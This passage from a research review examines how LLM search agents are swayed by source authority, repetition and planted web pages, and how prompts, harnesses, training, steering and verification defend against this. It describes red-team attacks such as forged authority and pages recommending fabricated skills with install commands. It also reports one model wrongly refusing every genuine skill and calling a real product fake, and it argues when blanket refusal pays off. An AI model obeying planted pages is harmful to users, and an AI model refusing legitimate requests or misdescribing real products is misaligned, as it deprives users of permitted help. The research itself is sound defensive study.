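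| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

The checklist made Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 better at telling valid statistics from impossible ones, but they also gave the honest analyst somewhat less weight. In Opus 4.5, the gap in influence between valid and impossible statistics grew from 0.01 to 0.22. In GPT-5.4, the influence of impossible statistics fell by 0.22, while that of valid ones fell by only 0.04. These changes suggest a milder conclusion than Pradhan and Goley's, which is that even the checklist produced blanket scepticism. In Qwen and OLMo, the checklist increased the influence of both kinds of statistics, perhaps because it drew attention to the source that reported the most numbers.

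The second prompt, which a developer could use in practice, worked less well. Opus 4.5's trust fell by 0.24 for impossible statistics and 0.05 for valid ones, but the other five models' trust fell by about the same amount for both. Some of the lost trust may have been excessive, since nobody can say exactly how far a lone analyst with sound data should move an estimate.

### The same defence on different models

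*SearchGEO*, the test that plants an attacker's pages among real search results, tried two defences on three of its more vulnerable models. One was a security prompt to scrutinise sources, compare them with one another and look for planted instructions. The prompt was based on guidelines from OWASP, an organisation that publishes lists of common software risks. The other defence was the default harness of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. A harness is the program around a model that supplies its instructions and tools.

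| Model | All attacks, no defence | All attacks, security prompt | All attacks, OpenClaw | Forged authority, no defence | Forged authority, OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% | 27.3% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 22.7% | 11.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% | 25.0% | 15.9% |

The security prompt reduced the attack success rate in all three models, by almost two-thirds in MiniMax M2.7 but by only about a fifth in Gemini 3 Flash. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* doesn't report whether the prompt also made the models reject genuine products.

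OpenClaw helped two models but made Gemini 3 Flash more than twice as likely to believe a forged authority. The overall success rate of attacks on Gemini rose by only 2.7 points, so the other five attacks must have become less successful, by about three points each on average. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would have missed how much worse Gemini had become at resisting forged authorities. The researchers didn't establish which part of OpenClaw caused the change. They recommend treating a model and its harness as a single system, so testing the model alone isn't enough.

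### Telling a model what to use

Asking a model to ignore the source seems to do little. When Khan and colleagues told their news editor not to favour any outlet, its choices barely changed, and in some cases it favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets more than before. Instructions that named a goal worked better. In their test with Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to prioritise price. When told to prioritise delivery time, it chose the fastest seller more often, up from 53.9% to 69.3%, but gave less weight to price.

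Song and colleagues found a similar pattern when they offered five models two equally suitable products, one from a site the model preferred and one from a site it avoided. Some product descriptions gave no price, and the models had often assumed that the preferred site would be cheap. The researchers tried three remedies separately: adding the same suitable price to both products, telling the model that the web address had no relation to price, and telling it that the avoided site was usually cheap. The table shows how often the model chose the preferred site's product. A model with no preference would choose it half the time.

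| Model | No remedy | Price added | Address said to be irrelevant to price | Avoided shop said to be cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Calling the address irrelevant changed the results by at most 1.3 points. Calling the avoided shop cheap had a much larger effect, but it replaced one assumption with another that might be false. The developer would also have to know which shop each model avoids.

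Adding the price is the safest of the three because it gives the model real evidence. It removed most of the preference in Tulu-3-8B but very little of it in Qwen3.5-27B, so a missing price can't be the main reason for Qwen's choices. For factual questions, the equivalent would be a search tool that returned a site's owner and an article's author along with the text. Nobody has tested whether this would reduce the influence of a famous name.

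### Hiding names and rating documents

Completely hiding names removed only part of the preference in Song and colleagues' experiment, and it also discards useful information. If a health agency and a content farm publish equally fluent articles about cinnamon, an agent that can't see who published them loses its best reason to believe the agency. Hiding names makes more sense for choosing between shirts, because the listing can include most of what the buyer needs to know.

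A developer could instead have the model rate its documents before it answers. In the small trial by Liu and colleagues, who created ConflictScore, this gained gpt-oss-20b fewer than two correct answers per thousand questions. Most of the improvement came from an earlier step, in which the program told the model which of its claims the documents disagreed about and asked it to answer again. That step raised accuracy from 82.60% to 85.03%. With a prompt that only encouraged attention to the evidence, accuracy was 83.87%.

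Pointing out conflicts can also turn right answers into wrong ones, though it seldom did so here. On questions where the documents conflicted, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers after the feedback and changed five of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4.1-mini corrected 16 of 43 wrong answers and changed eight of 207 right ones to wrong. The larger drawback is the amount of computation. The program compares every claim with every document, so a report with 40 claims and 20 documents would need 800 comparisons.

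### Reliability labels and approved lists

Human reviewers can also rate sources in advance. On 12 May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its browser extension would display its trust scores beside every source cited in ChatGPT and Gemini. NewsGuard doesn't describe the extension as sending scores to the model, so a user may see a low score beside a citation while the answer still relies on the cited page. Users also don't see scores for pages that the model read but didn't cite.

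Another defence is to give the model labels, but this did little in the experiment described in the first section, which tested one model with one form of label. A label that gave a reason, such as "a campaign group owns this site", might work better.

Limiting a chatbot to an approved list of publishers doesn't depend on how the model responds to a label. NewsGuard (2026) launched a chatbot called NewsGuard AI on 23 June. It answers only from about 12,000 publishers that the company's journalists have rated as generally reliable. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries* that it had expanded to France, Italy, Germany, Austria and the United Kingdom by late September. NewsGuard shares revenue with the publishers the chatbot cites.

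A list of approved publishers excludes a new content farm from the day it opens, while a list of banned sites excludes it only once someone adds it. But the approved list also excludes new honest sites until a reviewer gets to them. And approved publishers can still print unreliable material, because a fake expert can deceive their editors. Forbes, for example, quoted a Dr. Nicolaou who apparently doesn't exist.

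### Training a model to discount copies

Training can change a model's habits more directly than a prompt. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to stop favouring a claim merely because it appeared twice. They kept a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to match the answers the teacher gave when nothing was repeated. Training minimised this quantity:

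loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D measures the difference between two sets of answer probabilities and is zero when they are identical. The first part preserves the model's original source preferences, and the second penalises it for changing its answer when a table appears twice. The training examples cited newspapers and private individuals, while the test used government agencies and social media users, so the student had to apply what it had learned to new kinds of source.

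The researchers combined this training with a prompt to consider credibility. When a government agency's claim competed with a repeated claim that had no source, the combination reduced the effect of repetition on the model's preference from 45.9 to 9.55 points, a 79.2% drop. The model kept about 72.5% of its preference for the agency when nothing was repeated, which fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points. When a government agency competed with a social media user, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%, and the preference for the agency rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

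This is close to selective discounting, although the test covered only one small model answering multiple-choice questions about invented facts. The student also learns to match the teacher's preferences, so it will probably pick up any mistaken ones. After training, the model distinguished less between two users with separate tables and two users named above one table. If it has learned to discount any second document, it may also undervalue a second witness who investigated independently.

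### Balancing the training examples

Song and colleagues used training to remove a preference for Amazon from three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Before training, the models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress in 53.7% to 62.7% of comparisons between equally suitable products. The researchers then trained them on pairs in which one product was better, and each shop had the better one half the time. Afterwards the models chose Amazon in 49.7% to 51.9% of comparisons. When Amazon had the better product in only 20% of the training pairs, the preference reversed and the models chose it in 17.7% to 25.3% of comparisons.

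Balancing the training examples is reasonable for two shops selling the same shirt, but it would work poorly for a health agency and a content farm. If each was right in half the examples, the model would learn that the publisher's name is no guide to accuracy. Examples for factual sources should instead reflect how often each source is right on that subject, which someone has to measure first. The test products also met the same requirements, so the results don't show whether balanced training weakened useful knowledge, such as which shops are more likely to sell counterfeits.

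### Steering a model away from authority

Mammen and colleagues tried changing the model's internal activity while it answered, without further training. At each stage of processing, called a layer, a model represents text as a long list of numbers. A steering vector is a list of the same length that represents a quality, such as expertise. Adding the vector to the model's list strengthens that quality, and subtracting it weakens the quality.

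To build one, the researchers wrote correct answers to about 30 questions in each field, in styles that ranged from expert to beginner. They ran the answers through the model and calculated, for each layer:

steering vector = average activity for expert-style answers − average activity for beginner-style answers

If a layer had only two numbers, and they averaged (5, 2) for experts and (1, 1) for beginners, the vector would be the difference, (4, 1). Subtracting it from an activity of (6, 3) would leave (2, 2). In the researchers' tests, the subtraction tended to work best in roughly the middle third of the layers.

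Mammen and colleagues then gave the models medical questions in which a board-certified physician endorsed a wrong answer. Subtracting the vector brought accuracy back toward its level without an endorsement, while adding it made low-ranking endorsers more persuasive. None of the texts used to build the vector mentioned anyone's title, which suggests that an expert's style and an expert's title affect some of the same internal activity. The researchers tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters.

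Steering's main drawback would appear when the physician was right, but the paper doesn't report results for that case. By the earlier estimate, a physician who was right nine times out of ten would raise the DeepSeek model's score from about 54% to 85%. If steering removed all the physician's influence, the model would lose those 31 points. Steering can't distinguish a real physician from an invented one, so it would make more sense in a system where most endorsements are hostile. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

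### Checking authors, credentials and origins

Prompts, training and steering change how much a model trusts what it has already read. Verification gives the model new evidence, which could in principle lower its trust in Dr. Marwick, the invented endocrinologist, without lowering its trust in real doctors. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* calls for systems that trace where evidence came from, test whether sources are independent and follow chains of citations, but its experiments include none of these defences.

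Even an imperfect author check could help considerably. In the first section's example, half the endocrinologists' bylines are forged, so every page that carries one gets a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 4. Suppose a register search finds 90% of the genuine doctors but also matches 5% of the invented ones, because they share a real doctor's name. The ratio would then be about 3.3 for a page whose author appears in the register and about 1.06 for one whose author doesn't. A reader who started at even odds would reach 77% in the first case and 51% in the second, instead of 60% in both.

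The search misses one genuine doctor in ten, perhaps because the doctor registered in another country or under a former surname, and that doctor would now have almost no influence. An agent could reduce this error by trying a second source, such as a hospital's staff page, before giving up. It should also check whether the hospital lists the article among the doctor's publications, since a forger who puts a real endocrinologist's name on an article can't easily get it onto that list.

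An agent can compare an author's credentials with the topic without searching if the byline states the author's field. But an agent that applies this check too strictly would reject a good health reporter who has no medical degree. A mismatch is a reason to discount the author's opinion, but not the trials the author cites, which the agent can open and read.

Checking whether pages have separate origins is harder. An agent can compare the sites' owners, look for shared unusual wording and trace each claim to the first source that made it. But honest pages also share sources. If three newspapers reported the same trial of cinnamon, an agent that dismissed them as copies would lose evidence that the trial took place, while one that counted them as three trials would overstate the evidence that cinnamon works.

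These checks take time, and the agent has to repeat them for every question, while an attacker only has to write a few pages once. A developer could save time by storing the results for authors and sites that come up often, and by having the agent check only the sources that would change the answer. For example, if the health agency's page already settles the question, the agent doesn't need to find out who Dr. Marwick is.

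### When the safe answer is wrong

An agent that rejects everything unfamiliar can't be fooled by forged recommendations, but it is often useless. SearchGEO found an example when it asked models to recommend skills, add-ons that teach an agent to do a particular job. Installing a malicious skill could give an attacker access to the user's email or payroll. All ten scenarios concerned skills for OpenClaw, a real product.

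With genuine search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or the idea of an OpenClaw skill. GPT-5.4 mini gave a useful answer in all ten. The researchers then planted three pages recommending a fabricated skill. Claude refused in all ten cases, while GPT-5.4 mini accepted the fake skill every time and gave the exact command to install it.

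Neither model separated the real from the fake. Claude rejected both, and GPT-5.4 mini endorsed whatever the search results recommended. Yet these two models had been the most resistant in the main test, where GPT-5.4 mini seemed to rely on prior knowledge of supplements or password managers. It probably had much less prior knowledge of such new add-ons, which would explain why it followed the search results this time.

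The researchers repeated the attack with six fabricated skills for each of three systems: OpenClaw, Anthropic Skills and Hermes Agent. Claude accepted none of the 18, GPT-5.4 mini accepted 17 and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16.

Claude's false rejections may be specific to OpenClaw, since it made none in three cases with genuine results about Hermes Agent or in eight about ordinary developer tools. They also depended on the stakes. When the researchers changed four of the OpenClaw tasks so that the skill would only read information, for example to summarise flight prices instead of booking flights, Claude no longer denied that the product was legitimate, but it still gave no useful answer in three of the four.

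Refusing everything can be the cheaper mistake when the stakes are high. Suppose that installing a fake skill does k times as much harm as missing a genuine one. An agent that can't tell them apart should refuse them all if

share of fakes > 1 ÷ (1 + k)

For a payroll skill, k might be 50, and refusal is better if more than about 2% of the skills on offer are fake. For a summary of flight prices, k might be 1, and refusal is better only if most are fake. Even a justified refusal should be accurate. An agent can honestly say "I can't confirm that this skill is safe," but telling the user that a real product is fabricated is false. It could also help an attacker discredit a competitor, because planting enough fakes around a real brand might lead cautious agents to reject the brand as well.

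### Who should set the list of trusted sources

An approved list transfers the judgment from the model to the people who write the list. NewsGuard says its journalists rate outlets on nine criteria and that its chatbot excludes hoaxes spread by Russian and Chinese disinformation networks. Human reviewers can do things that agents seldom do, such as asking a publisher who owns a site, and they can publish their reasons. Without such a list, models still favour some publishers over others, but nobody chose those preferences deliberately, and publishers cannot appeal against them.

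In an ABC 17 News article, NewsGuard's co-founder Gordon Crovitz calls the leading models' susceptibility to foreign disinformation "sobering" and presents it as a reason for the company's chatbot. NewsGuard's own evidence of this susceptibility is mixed. The chatbots that NPR tested with NewsGuard mostly corrected false stories from foreign states, though they had access to the open web. NewsGuard's election audit, described by Novaknown, better supports the argument for a list, because the chatbots in it almost never told users that a cited site was partisan.

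Sibarium (2026), in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, criticizes NewsGuard in the *Washington Free Beacon*, a conservative American outlet. NewsGuard has offered its ratings to AI developers since February 2023, and Sibarium objects that they rank Chinese propaganda above many American news sources. Part of this disagreement is political, but giving a whole outlet a single score makes such disputes hard to avoid. A state newspaper may be accurate about train timetables and dishonest about a border dispute, and one number can't reflect both. If several AI companies buy the same ratings, one mistake could also affect all their products, whereas the mistaken preferences of individual models might differ.

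Schuster and colleagues argue that no ranking of sources is right in every context, which suggests that different questions need different rankings. Few people would object if an assistant relied on medicine regulators for drug doses or on official registers for company accounts. Political news has no comparable authority, so an assistant could show ratings from more than one organisation and let users choose among them. Khan and colleagues similarly suggest letting users adjust or override a model's source preferences. Some users might then approve only outlets they already agree with, and the assistant would give them answers that repeat their existing opinions, with citations that appear to support them.

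A list of rated sources does less harm when an agent treats it as evidence than when the agent uses it to exclude every source not on it. The agent would give a well-rated source more credibility on the subjects where it had earned that rating, and would check an unrated source instead of rejecting it. If it found the hospital pharmacist's unrated page on cinnamon, for example, it would look the pharmacist up before deciding whether to use the page.
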